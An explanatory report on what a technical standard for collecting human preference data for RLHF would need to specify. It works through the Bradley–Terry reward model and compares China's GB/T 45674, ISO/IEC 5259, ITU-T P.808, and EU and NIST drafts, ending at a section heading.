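# What a technical standard for human preference data collection would need to specify

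## How preference data is collected, and what a technical standard does

Preference data records which of two or more responses to the same prompt a person judged better, and sometimes how much better or why. Companies that build chatbots collect it from paid or volunteer annotators and train their models on it. The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from the premise that most people can tell a good answer from a bad one when they see both, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good answer.

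A technical standard is a published document that states requirements for a product, service or process, ideally in terms that someone else can check. Standards exist for circuit-breakers, testing laboratories and greenhouse gas reports. The tasks involved in producing preference data determine how much of that work a standard could cover in the same way.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. Engineers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. The public template is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022)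 describes in some detail. That account is old, but laboratories have published little since. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods behind it.

### One comparison, from prompt to label

OpenAI took most of InstructGPT's prompts from customers of its commercial interface, and its annotators wrote a smaller number. Staff removed duplicates and prompts that contained personal information. More than 96% of the resulting dataset was in English. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to collect preferences. Annotators judge responses only to the prompts they are given, so preference data doesn't cover a language or topic that is missing from the prompts.

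The laboratory then samples two or more responses to the rice question, normally from its own model. Models phrase their answers differently, and preferences between one model's answers are a less reliable guide to preferences between another's. Laboratories therefore want "on-policy" data, a term that Lambert uses loosely for responses from the current family of models. Comparisons soon become less useful if a team cannot train on them, so laboratories collect them in rounds, each with a newer version of the model. A standard that held data back for months of review would make the data less useful.

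Next the comparison goes to an annotator, who reads both answers, follows written guidelines and records a choice, called the label. The form of the label varies. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no middle and so forces a choice. Before training, the team reduced the eight points to a plain A or B, which discarded the strength of the preference. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine responses at once, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. A company could therefore truthfully report 36 comparisons when one person had considered one prompt once. The label is also only relative, because both answers about rice may be wrong and the annotator still picks the less wrong one.

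Labels arrive in batches and are then checked. Lambert sketches a contract worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The buyer and seller use the first weeks to settle their methods, and they expect to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. Typical checks include gold questions (comparisons with an expected answer set in advance, mixed into the ordinary work) and a second look by a reviewer. By the time training starts, the dataset may differ a good deal from the raw labels (all labels as annotators first gave them), because some have been dropped and others perhaps corrected. If several people judged the rice question, their labels may also have been combined into one value (aggregation).

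### From label to training signal

Say that four annotators compared the two rice answers and three of them preferred A. To turn such choices into numbers, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which long predates chatbots. It gives each response a hidden strength p, greater than zero, and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at pA/(pA + pB). Writing each strength as exp(r), where r can be any number, and dividing through by exp(rA) gives:

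P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

For a 75% preference, exp(−(rA − rB)) must equal 1/3, so the gap between the scores is ln 3, about 1.10. An even split means a gap of zero, and a 90% preference means a gap of ln 9, about 2.20. Because the predicted preference depends only on the gap, adding five to both scores doesn't change it, and a reward of 7 is good or bad only relative to another score.

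The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. Engineers train it to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, which amounts to minimising this quantity, averaged over the dataset:

loss = −ln P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

A gap of zero gives a loss of 0.69 on one label. A gap of 1.10 gives a loss of 0.29 if it agrees with the label and 1.39 if it disagrees. If the laboratory keeps all four labels on the rice question, three for A and one for B, the average loss is lowest at a gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. If it takes a majority vote first and keeps a single label for A, a wider gap always gives a smaller loss, and only the limits of training stop the gap from growing. Lambert notes that most teams make one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. The way a laboratory handles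 disagreement among annotators therefore changes the training target, and the finished dataset may not show which method it used.

The reward model's scores then replace the annotators' judgments. In the last step of InstructGPT's training, the language model answered prompts from a set of 31,000 without human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its state at the start of this step.

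Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, works without a reward model and optimises "directly on preference data", as *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) puts it. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but computes the scores differently. A response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model in training to its probability under the starting model, multiplied by a constant. Training on the rice comparison then makes A more likely relative to B. DPO and reward-model training both start from a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, so a standard for collecting this data can leave the choice of algorithm to the laboratory.

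### Who controls what

Four parties usually have a hand in a label.

| Party | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Laboratory | The purpose of the judgements, the prompts and responses, the budget, the final say on the guidelines, and all filtering, aggregation and training after delivery |
| Vendor (a company that recruits and manages annotators for a laboratory) | Recruitment, schedules, training, quality checks before delivery and, as a rule, rates of pay |
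| Platform (the software or marketplace where annotators work) | The layout of the screen, the assignment of tasks, the logs of time and activity, sometimes the payments |
| Annotator | The judgement, and the time and care that go into it |

One company can be both a vendor and a platform, and a laboratory can hire annotators itself. OpenAI found about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a vendor. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that it works with "data work platforms" to engage people for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", and that its procurement contracts include wellness standards for these workers.

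Lambert describes data vendors repeatedly failing to deliver what they had contracted for until the customer threatened legal or financial action. Default contract terms also often bar the customer from publishing the data. Writing a standard is harder because the laboratory and the vendor may each hold only part of the record. For example, the laboratory may not know what an annotator earned per hour, and the vendor may not know which labels the laboratory discarded.

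### Where people still make the comparisons

Much of this work no longer needs people. In mathematics and programming, software can often check whether an answer is right, and laboratories train directly on the result. Elsewhere, a second AI model can compare the answers, which is called AI feedback. Lambert puts the price of a single human preference in 2026 at around $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, compared with less than one cent for a model's.

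Developers still collect human comparisons. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback is consistent but biased, so its errors lean the same way throughout a dataset and can carry over into the trained model. In some studies, the best mix sent difficult cases to people and the rest to a model. Lambert advises newcomers to start with AI feedback and expects larger operations to add human feedback later. He also says companies often regard their human data as a major competitive advantage, which may be why the balance between the two sources in leading models is not public.

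Laboratories disclose that they use preference data, but not how much. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a type of disclosure required by the EU's AI Act, lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" in the training set for Claude Opus 5. It does not separate human from machine judgements or give a number for either. It names one source outside the paid workforce, users who press the thumbs-up, thumbs-down or other feedback buttons.

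People's judgements are also used earlier, to train models that write grading criteria. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preferences and rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer, as the two dominant forms of feedback in fields where answers can't be checked automatically. Preferences can also help produce rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used human choices between research reports to train a model that writes a new rubric for each question. With human preferences as the reward, its rubrics matched about 65% of the human choices in a test set, while general-purpose rubrics written by people did little better than chance. Human preferences remained the main training signal, supplemented by automatic scores. Each human comparison used this way affects many later machine judgements, so a careless one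 does more damage than it would as a single row in a large dataset. That seems a better argument for a standard than the volume of human comparisons, which may well be shrinking.

### What a technical standard is

Two international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), publish a joint vocabulary called *Conformity assessment* (2020). It defines a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". The requirement can be detailed or general, and it can concern a product, process, set of data, person or organisation.

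In a technical standard, "shall" marks a requirement, which anyone claiming to meet the standard must follow, while "should" marks a recommendation, which leaves room to do otherwise. But in the occupational-safety newsletter *KANBrief*, Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015) warn that judges and contractual partners may still expect a company to have known and followed the non-binding parts. They advise committees to decide whether a requirement is necessary and, if not, to consider leaving it out. A preference-data standard with few requirements and many recommendations would therefore be more demanding than its drafters might think.

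Rules also differ in whether they govern the process or the result. A process rule might say "At least three annotators shall label each comparison." An auditor can check this by counting annotators, but three careless people satisfy it as well as three careful ones. A result rule might say "Annotators shall agree on at least 70% of comparisons." This leaves the vendor free to choose its methods, but the vendor could reach 70% by dropping the hard comparisons.

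A standard has no legal force of its own. Companies adopt it voluntarily, unless a buyer writes it into a contract or a legislature refers to it in a law. China already has a standard for data annotation. Anthropic's wellness standards for annotators are a small example of the use of contracts, since they are a private document that binds the platforms because they signed it.

Conformity assessment is the demonstration that an organisation, or whatever else the requirements apply to, fulfils them. ISO/IEC sorts it by who does the checking:

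- A first-party assessment comes from the organisation under assessment, or from a consultant whom it controls.
- A second-party assessment comes from someone with an interest as a user, such as a purchaser.
- A third-party assessment comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no such interest.

A laboratory that audits how its vendor recruits and trains annotators is a second party, because it buys the vendor's work. When the laboratory reviews its own filtering and aggregation, it is a first party, even if it hires outside consultants to do the review.

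The rules for checking compliance need a separate text. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), a guide to drafting checkable standards, treats requirements, methods of assessment and the rules of an assessment scheme as distinct types of provision. For preference data, "annotators shall receive the guidelines before their first task" is a requirement. The way an auditor samples records to confirm that they did is a method of assessment, and a rule about who may act as auditor belongs to the scheme.

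A standard works only if its requirements are worded so that an auditor can check them. If it says "guidelines shall be clear", two auditors could read the same guidelines, reach opposite verdicts and have no way to settle the disagreement. If it says "each label shall carry the version number of the guidelines in force", an auditor can draw a few hundred labels at random, look for the number on each, and compare the label's date with the archive of guidelines. This rule does not make the guidelines clearer, but without the number nobody can tell afterwards which instructions a label reflects. Those instructions may well change during a contract, especially in the early weeks when the buyer and vendor are still settling what they want.

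A candidate rule must therefore be precise, checkable by an outsider, and supported by evidence that it matters. "Annotators shall wait ten seconds before answering" is precise, and an outsider could check it because the platform logs the time, but it would be a pointless burden unless someone had shown that the wait improves the labels. Such evidence is often scarce. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites a review of major RLHF papers which found that most methods sections gave no figure for agreement between annotators.

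## What existing standards already require

China has a national standard that explicitly defines preference data and sets rules for the people who produce it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has a standard for the similar task of paying strangers to rate speech recordings over the internet. Other standards, some published and some in draft, treat labelling as one step in managing data of any kind. Standards committees have agreed on many rules, though some are hard to apply to a choice between two chatbot answers.

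### China's definition of preference data

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (GB/T 45674-2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks a recommended standard, which companies adopt voluntarily. Its drafters included Tsinghua and Peking universities, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and several companies that might have to follow it, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud.

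Most of the rules apply to the "organiser", whoever organises the annotators and is directly responsible for the quality of their work. In practice that is the vendor, or the laboratory if it hires annotators itself. The "data requester" orders the data and can use the standard to inspect a delivery before accepting it. The scope also covers third-party assessment. Like ISO and IEC documents, the Chinese text uses separate words for requirements (应, "shall") and recommendations (宜, "should").

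Clause 3.7 defines preference data annotation as scoring or ranking responses by preference. Annotators receive either a good and a bad response or several different responses to the same prompt. According to a note, the bad examples are used to train the model, through reinforcement learning or similar methods, to make such responses less likely.

An annex gives the example of a user who is going to Beijing and asks for an introduction to the city. The good response describes the city's history, landmarks such as the Forbidden City and the Great Wall at Badaling, the business district and the opera, and wishes the user a pleasant trip. The bad response, only two sentences long, calls Beijing one of China's most important cities, then advises against going there and recommends Nanjing instead. According to a note, the bad response breaks the requirement in clause 8.2 that responses be useful.

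Hardly anyone would choose the Nanjing answer, so the example gives little help with the comparisons that laboratories buy. Those responses normally come from one model, and both would introduce Beijing. One might be longer and the other more practical, or one might be better written but get a date wrong. The definition refers to preference, but the annex uses a written criterion to decide between the responses. The annex also shows only a good response and a bad one, although the definition allows scores and rankings. The standard has no rules on the number of points on a scale, ties, the order of responses, or the number of people who judge each pair.

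### Guidelines, training and roles

Clause 6 requires annotation guidelines to state at least the objective, data format, method and quality measures. Organisers write separate guidelines for "functional" annotation, which teaches a model to do tasks, and "safety" annotation, which makes its responses safer. Both sets must cover labelling and review. Functional guidelines need good and bad examples and ways to recognise risky content. Safety guidelines need worked examples of how to answer a risky prompt. The guidelines must also explain how to spot a wrong annotation, how to verify results and what to do in a security incident.

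An outsider can check most of this list by reading the guidelines. It is harder to establish whether the guidelines are any good, because the clause also requires them to "guide" annotators towards data that is true, accurate, objective and diverse, but includes no test of whether they do. It also gives the organiser no way to rank these qualities when they conflict, and an annotator needs that ranking when the better-written answer has the wrong date.

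Annotators must complete training and pass an examination before they start work (clause 7.1). The training covers the guidelines, the platform, verification methods, data security, typical risks and legal compliance. The examination tests knowledge of the relevant law and the ability to understand the guidelines, use the platform, judge safety risks and manage data securely. Organisers keep the records, repeat the training and examination at regular intervals and whenever the guidelines change significantly, and suspend or remove annotators who fail.

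The retraining rule would matter a lot for preference data, because guidelines often change in the first weeks of a contract. The standard doesn't define a significant change, so an organiser could treat a new policy on refusals as a small clarification. It also doesn't set a pass mark for the examination or require it to include sample comparisons.

Clause 7.2 divides the workforce into four roles:

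- The executor labels the data.
- The reviewer checks the executor's results for quality and safety.
- The arbitrator gives the final result when several executors disagree or someone disputes a label.
- The supervisor inspects samples of everyone's work and deals with security risks.

The same person may not both label and review within one task. For an auditor, this is among the best rules in the document, because the platform's logs record who labelled and who reviewed each item, and the auditor only has to look for names that appear in both roles. The rule's purpose is also obvious, since people tend to overlook their own mistakes.

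Arbitration under clause 7.3 raises more difficulties because it reduces a split among executors to one label. Suppose that two answers describe Beijing, one at length and one in a few practical lines, and that three executors split two to one. The arbitrator makes a final ruling, and the organiser records it. A label that passes goes forward, and one that fails is annotated again or discarded. The laboratory therefore receives a single label, which has the same effect on training as a majority vote.

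The clause applies only when several people have labelled the same item, but the standard never requires more than one executor per item. An organiser who buys one label per comparison will therefore rarely need an arbitrator and will have few disagreements to report, without doing anything to improve the labels.

The rules on corrections preserve more of the history. When someone corrects a label, the organiser must record who made the original, who changed it, both versions and both times (clause 8.1). An auditor could use these entries to recover the original versions of corrected labels. For arbitration, the standard requires only a "record", without specifying that it include each executor's original choice. Adding that requirement would take little effort.

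### Numerical thresholds

The Standardization Administration of China also recommends that at least 3% of all annotations concern safety and that each type of risk have at least 200 items. It requires the organiser to void a batch if more than 5% of the safety items in it fail verification.

The two recommendations can give very different numbers of items. In a dataset of 10,000 annotations, 3% is 300 items, enough for only one type of risk at 200 items per type. Ten types would need 2,000 items, a fifth of the dataset. The 200-item figure therefore matters more for small datasets, and the 3% figure matters more for very large ones.

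Read literally, the 5% rule can pass a batch even when far more than 5% of the items checked are unsafe. Verification may use a random sample, but the rule divides the number of failures by all the safety items in the batch. If a checker draws 100 of a batch's 1,000 safety items and finds 20 unsafe, 20% of the sample has failed, but the rule counts this as 2%, so the batch passes. More than half of those 100 items would have to fail before the rule applied. The standard also requires a reviewer to approve every safety item, but it doesn't state whether rejections at that stage count towards the 5%. A failure threshold for preference data would need to specify the sample size and divide by it.

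The document gives no reason for any of the three numbers. They may come from the drafters' experience, but a company that wanted to argue for 2% or 10% would find no evidence in the document against either figure.

For preference data, the safety rules apply mainly to the preferred response, which must contain no risky content and deal with the prompt safely and reasonably. The rejected response may be risky, because it shows the model what to avoid. In one of the annex's examples, the preferred response refuses to help with pirated software, while the rejected one offers download addresses.

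Much of the remaining verification concerns the responses more than the choice between them. Checkers confirm that a response fits the prompt, and they correct grammar and poor wording. They treat a distinctive style or personal language as a defect unless the task calls for it. These checks make sense when annotators write the answers themselves, but when annotators compare two model outputs, correcting the grammar would change the text they judged. No check tests whether the same annotator would make the same choice again, or whether a different annotator would agree.

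### How an assessor reaches a verdict

Clause 9 sets out how to assess whether the requirements are met. It has four parts, on platforms, guidelines, people and verification, each with a method, an expected result and a verdict. For the guidelines, the assessor reads the document, and the expected result is that it states the objective, format, method and quality measures. The verdict is "meets the requirements" if the organiser meets every expected result in that part, and "does not meet the requirements" otherwise.

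Some of the methods are more demanding and don't depend on anyone's opinion of the data. The assessor tests the platform's logs by performing typical user actions and then checking that the entries are accurate. The assessor checks compliance with the training rule by comparing the list of working annotators with the examination records.

The assessor must check that the annotations are reasonable, true, accurate, objective and diverse. Without a sample size or a definition of diversity, two assessors could easily reach different conclusions. The verdict is also too crude to distinguish an organiser whose guidelines lack only an emergency procedure from one with hardly any guidelines.

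The standard treats the 3% recommendation more carefully. The assessor looks up the share of safety annotations, but the expected results don't include it, so an organiser with 1% can still pass and the recommendation doesn't become a requirement during an audit. The standard doesn't specify who may act as an assessor, or how often, so anyone running a certification scheme would have to write those rules separately.

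### What counts as safety

This standard broadly uses the Chinese word 安全, which means both safety and security. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated an earlier draft as *Cybersecurity Technology*. The translation's introduction says the term covers physical safety, disinformation, and censorship of content that criticises Communist Party rule or presents China in an unflattering light. The annex to the final text also treats instructions for a perpetual-motion machine as a safety issue, because they badly contradict scientific knowledge.

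The list of risks is in a companion standard on generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025. If political criticism counts as a risk, an annotator who prefers a critical answer produces a failed item, and enough failed items void the batch. The audit procedure would be the same with any other list. A standard can therefore settle a contested question about values by referring to an appendix, and an auditor who only checks conformity would have no reason to raise it.

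The companion standard also links the annotation rules more closely to the law. According to its introduction, it supports the registration and testing of AI services that can shape public opinion, and it refers readers to GB/T 45674 for annotation. GB/T 45674 can therefore affect what officials expect from a company, even though it is voluntary. But the introduction to *Cybersecurity Technology*, CSET's translation of the companion standard, questions whether the stricter measures are enforceable, given fierce competition and the speed at which Chinese companies release models.

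GB/T 45674 also refers to GB/T 42755-2023, an older general standard on labelling data for machine learning. It takes its definition of a data requester from that standard and requires organisers to follow clause 5.1.1 of it, on how the requester describes a task. Because the reference is dated, the 2023 edition continues to apply within GB/T 45674 even if a later edition replaces it. Drafters of a preference-data standard could also cite existing general rules instead of rewriting them.

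GB/T 45674 sets no requirements for annotators' pay or the make-up of the workforce. An organiser could comply using only poorly paid annotators from a single city. The standard's definition of annotation includes automated methods, and organisers may use generative AI to help with labelling if they obey the relevant law. They do not have to mark which labels came from a machine, although a laboratory paying for human judgement would presumably want to know which ones did.

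### ISO/IEC's data quality series

The nearest international text is the ISO/IEC series *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)*. Part 4, ISO/IEC 5259-4:2024, covers processes for handling data in most kinds of machine learning, from acquisition to disposal.

ISO sells the full text, but samples are free. The contents page lists a clause on labelling, with headings for specifications, participants' roles, tools, task assignment, process control, quality checking and revision of results. That list overlaps heavily with the Chinese standard. Preferences, comparisons and disagreement do not appear in any of the headings. A separate clause covers reinforcement learning. A team working on RLHF would have to consult both clauses, because its annotators label data that is then used in reinforcement learning.

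A sample of the final draft from ISO/IEC also includes the clause on principles, which recommends that organisations define and document principles for data quality. The matters to consider include suitability for the task, measurable targets, fairness and the documentation of progress. They also include protecting the health and well-being of annotators, which has no equivalent in GB/T 45674. But this provision is a recommendation, and an organisation could follow it with a sentence in a policy document.

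The series defines data quality as a characteristic of data that meets the organisation's own requirements in a specified context. This is sensible for most industrial data, because a hospital and a car maker need different things. But a laboratory collecting preference data could set no requirement for agreement between annotators, deliver labels that agree no better than chance, and still meet the definition. An outsider could check that the laboratory had requirements and met them, but the laboratory would still choose what they were.

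Part 4 describes a process that organisations can use to meet the requirements in Part 3. Part 3 is just as general. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a European project entry for Part 3, it sets requirements for a quality management process but leaves detailed methods and metrics to its users. In November 2024, both parts were at the enquiry stage of becoming European standards. A preference-data standard could build on this series for general matters, such as who approves a dataset, and add the specific rules the series lacks.

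Annotators and outside researchers would have to buy the standard to find out what a vendor has promised. The ITU, by contrast, offers its standard for speech ratings as a free download.

### Speech ratings as a model

Telephone engineers have long needed to know how good a connection sounds, and automatic measures have been a poor substitute for listeners. ITU-T, the ITU's standardisation arm, first wrote methods for laboratory tests, where researchers control the room and the equipment. Later it wrote Recommendation P.808, *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach*, for tests in which people listen at home on their own devices. The current edition, from June 2021, replaces one from 2018.

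P.808 is a close model for preference data collection because in both cases an organiser pays people it never meets for opinions that can't be checked against a correct answer, and has to separate honest responses from careless ones.

*An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation* (Naderi and Cutler, 2020) describes the procedure in the recommendation's 2018 edition. Workers begin with a qualification job that tests their hearing and language proficiency and collects information on their listening device, their demographics and any direct involvement in work on speech quality. The organiser then invites a random selection of eligible workers to a training job or straight to the rating job. During the rating, further tests check that the surroundings are quiet enough and that the worker has headphones on both ears. The rating job also mixes the real questions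 with gold questions and with trapping questions that catch workers who aren't paying attention.

In the basic method, listeners rate one recording at a time on a scale. The 2021 edition also covers comparison category rating, which looks much more like a preference label. The listener hears an original and a processed recording in random order, without knowing which is which, and rates the second against the first on a seven-point scale from −3 ("much worse") to 3 ("much better"). Naderi and Cutler, who built a version of this test before the 2021 edition appeared, added a trap in which both recordings are the same. Someone who rates one of them much better has probably not listened. Two identical chatbot responses would catch inattentive raters in the same way, at least on a scale that allows a tie.

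Their software also applies two sets of criteria to each submission. It accepts the submission if the worker played every recording to the end, wore both earphones and passed the trapping question. It uses the ratings only if the worker also passed the test of surroundings, answered the gold question correctly and varied the ratings enough. Acceptance normally triggers payment on such platforms, so a worker in a noisy room can be paid even if the researchers discard the ratings. A preference-data standard could adopt this separation so that laboratories can discard data without reducing workers' pay.

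Naderi and Cutler departed from the prescribed order by moving qualification into the first rating task, which cut the total time by a factor of four to five. A separate qualification job had slowed their tests because they had to wait for a limited group of invited workers to return. They also warn that the people who eventually do the rating may not represent the intended population. Preference comparisons become outdated as the model changes, so it would be safer for a standard to require that annotators qualify before their labels count than to specify which job comes first.

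### Where the likeness fails

Speech researchers can compare crowd ratings with laboratory ratings. Naderi and Cutler collected crowd ratings for 200 English recordings, covering 50 kinds of transmission fault, that an earlier laboratory study had rated. They received an average of 260 valid ratings per fault and drew 96 at random to match the number from the laboratory. Over ten such draws, the average crowd and laboratory scores had a linear correlation of 0.954 and typically differed by about 0.24 points.

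The laboratory score is an average of opinions rather than an objective measure of speech quality, but engineers already trusted it, and the comparison showed that the cheaper procedure produces much the same ranking. Chatbot responses have no equivalent trusted score. A laboratory could give annotators a quiet room and more time, but nobody has established that other labels should match theirs. ITU-T describes its crowd methods as a complement to laboratory tests, whereas a preference-data standard would have no established method to complement.

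Repetition is a check that does carry over. In another experiment, Naderi and Cutler had five separate groups of workers rate the same 700 recordings on five days. The tested systems' average scores correlated at 0.994 across the runs. A laboratory could similarly repeat a set of comparisons with new annotators. High agreement would show that the procedure gives stable results, but not that the annotators had noticed the factual errors, since all the groups could prefer the same confidently stated mistake.

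Averaging also makes speech tests much easier. Each fault had dozens of ratings, so one careless listener barely moved the mean. A preference dataset may hold thousands of different comparisons with one label each, so no other ratings offset a careless label. P.808's analysis works best for preference data when the question is which of two models people prefer overall, and it helps less when every label becomes a training example.

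Listeners in a P.808 speech quality test report their own impression of a short recording, while preference annotators often apply the laboratory's guidelines and may need to check facts or run code. Prior expertise also matters differently. P.808 includes a question about whether workers have a professional connection to speech quality, whereas a laboratory buying comparisons of medical answers may well want doctors.

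ITU-T's 2018 technical report *Subjective evaluation of media quality using a crowdsourcing approach* gives guidance only for passive listening and viewing, not for interactive services. The scope of the 2021 edition of P.808 likewise leaves conversational tests for further study. A chatbot is an interactive service, so these texts don't cover the work of an annotator who judges the tenth turn of a conversation.

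Crowdworkers differ considerably in demographics and income, both between and within platforms, and the technical report advises organisers to use adequate sampling where these differences may affect the results. These differences probably affect opinions about political or medical answers more than ratings of telephone sound quality, so the advice applies to preference data at least as well.

### Drafts in Europe and the United States

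The European Union's AI Act requires good data governance for high-risk AI systems, and European committees are writing the technical details, including a dataset standard provisionally numbered prEN 18284. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, work on the standard began in September 2024, and it will set metrics for qualities such as representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists it as still under development in July 2026.

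*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), written by the working group's convenor, outlines the group's draft as it stood in June 2025. The draft covers annotations in a separate section from raw data, with parts on biased annotations and on "poisoned" ones, which somebody has corrupted on purpose. This separation suits preference data well because a fair set of prompts can still receive biased labels, which a check on the prompts would miss.

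Article 10 of the Act lists annotation, labelling and aggregation among the practices that need governance. It also covers assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". For preference data, that would require a company to record whether a label stands for the annotator's own taste or the company's policy. Article 10 also requires data to be free of errors as far as possible. This is hard to apply when three annotators prefer A and one prefers B, because the fourth label may be an honest opinion. A standard could count wrong clicks and guideline breaches as errors, but not minority preferences. Article 10 applies only to high-risk systems, so a general chatbot may fall outside it.

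Davenport's committee has chosen not to standardise the part of Article 10 that permits using sensitive personal data to detect bias, partly because it is a conditional permission rather than a requirement. The committee also lacked earlier work to build on, and Davenport asks how anyone would standardise words like "strictly necessary". A committee on preference data would face a similar difficulty with words such as "helpful" and "harmless".

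In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing a "zero draft", a full proposal that it will hand to a standards body. The first public version, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), came out in July 2026. It covers what organisations publish about their datasets and models but does not limit how they collect the data. Comments closed on 16 September 2026, and NIST plans to revise the text and submit it to the American committee that takes part in ISO and IEC's work on AI.

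The draft has one field for the annotation process and its guidelines, and another for the role of annotators and how their agreement is measured. It also lists preference tuning and RLHF among the training stages for which a company might describe its data. But both annotation fields are only recommended, so a company can leave them empty and still claim conformity. According to the draft, whoever designs an assessment scheme may turn recommendations into requirements, so a government or large customer could insist on those two fields without waiting for a new standard.

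### Has anyone started on preference data itself?

Portail Qualité's data sheet lists no standard specifically for preference data among the major projects of the main international and European AI committees. The closest international entry concerns the quality of data that generative AI produces, which is a different subject. The sheet names 13 of the international committee's 48 projects in development and 17 of the European committee's 35, so a smaller project could be missing. On this evidence, GB/T 45674 is the closest to a preference-data standard. It has a definition, one easy example and general rules that apply to all annotation.

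The table below shows what the main texts provide for each part of the work. The entries for ISO/IEC 5259-4 and the European draft are based on public samples and outlines, and a dash means that these show no provision. Pay is the largest gap, though rules on it exist elsewhere. For example, the principles of Fairwork, a project that rates work platforms, include the expectation that piece-rate workers earn at least their local minimum wage.

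| Part of the work | GB/T 45674 | ISO/IEC 5259-4 | ITU-T P.808 | prEN 18284 (draft) | NIST draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the judgements | Guidelines must state the objective | Data should suit the task | Listeners' opinion of speech quality | Design choices | Intended task, recommended |
| Guidelines | Required contents | Heading on specifications | Example qualification and training jobs | Section on annotations | Description recommended |
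| Form of the question | Scores or rankings, no further rule | – | Rating scales and test procedure | – | No separate field |
| Qualification and checks | Training, examination and review required | Headings on roles and quality checking | Qualification job, gold and trapping questions | Parts on poisoned and biased annotations | Quality control, optional |
| Pay and conditions | None | Health and well-being, as a principle | No pay rule in Naderi and Cutler's account | – | No field |
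| Disagreement | Arbitrator decides | – | Ratings averaged | – | Method for agreement, recommended |
| Make-up of the workforce | None | – | Qualification job asks for demographics | – | No field for demographics |
| Records | Logs, examinations, rulings and corrections required | Documentation, as a principle | Section on reporting results | Sections on release and maintenance | Subject of the whole draft |

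## Whose judgement the labels are meant to express

China's annotation standard requires guidelines to state an objective. An organiser could comply by writing "to make the chatbot more helpful" without telling annotators whether to apply the company's idea of helpfulness, the public's or their own. The laboratory would then not know what to do when annotators prefer an answer that its own staff consider worse.

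### Three roles for annotators

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles annotators can have: extension, evidence and authority. The difference between these roles matters when annotators and designers disagree. Suppose a user asks for comments on a weak short story, and the model produces a blunt answer and a gentle one. The designers prefer the gentle answer, but most annotators choose the blunt one.

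- Under extension, annotators stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case. They should choose what the designers would choose, so here they made a mistake, and the designers can simply correct the labels.
- Under evidence, annotators may know something that the designers don't, so the designers should reconsider. The evidence can concern a fact, such as whether blunt comments lead to better second drafts, or what a community thinks, such as whether most writers want bluntness.
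- Under authority, annotators decide on behalf of a wider population. The designers should train the model towards the blunt answer even if they still think the gentle one is better.

A lone annotator has no such authority. According to Coyne, a group can acquire it, as "a sort of 'mini-legislature'", if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the company agrees to follow them. An obvious objection is that the company hires these people, writes the question and decides how to count the answers. Coyne replies that governments also set up independent agencies and then stay out of their decisions. That comparison may overstate the panel's independence, since a company can usually drop its panel more easily than a government can abolish an agency.

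The role affects four choices in the design of the work. The table follows Coyne's account and splits evidence into its two forms.

| Role | Whom to choose | Wording that suits it | How to validate | How to aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare with the designers' own labels, or measure agreement | One label is usually enough, with disagreement treated as noise |
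| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Measure agreement | One label is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Avoid both designers' labels and agreement targets | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative group | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Avoid both designers' labels and agreement targets | Needs a moral argument, with majority rule as a starting point |

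*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the wording of a question can matter. Crowdworkers judged 2,000 items in each of four invented settings, including a dress code and a pet policy for apartment buildings. One group answered factual questions, such as whether a dog was large. Another group saw the rule and decided whether the dog broke it. The rule depended entirely on the features covered by the factual questions, so the two groups should have reached the same verdicts. Instead, the factual answers implied more violations in all four settings, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and by less than 8 for clothing and online comments. The gap persisted when the researchers told people in the factual condition about the context. A laboratory that wants annotators to apply its policy should therefore ask them whether a response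 breaks the policy, rather than ask about the response's features and infer the verdict from their answers.

### Applying a rule or giving a view

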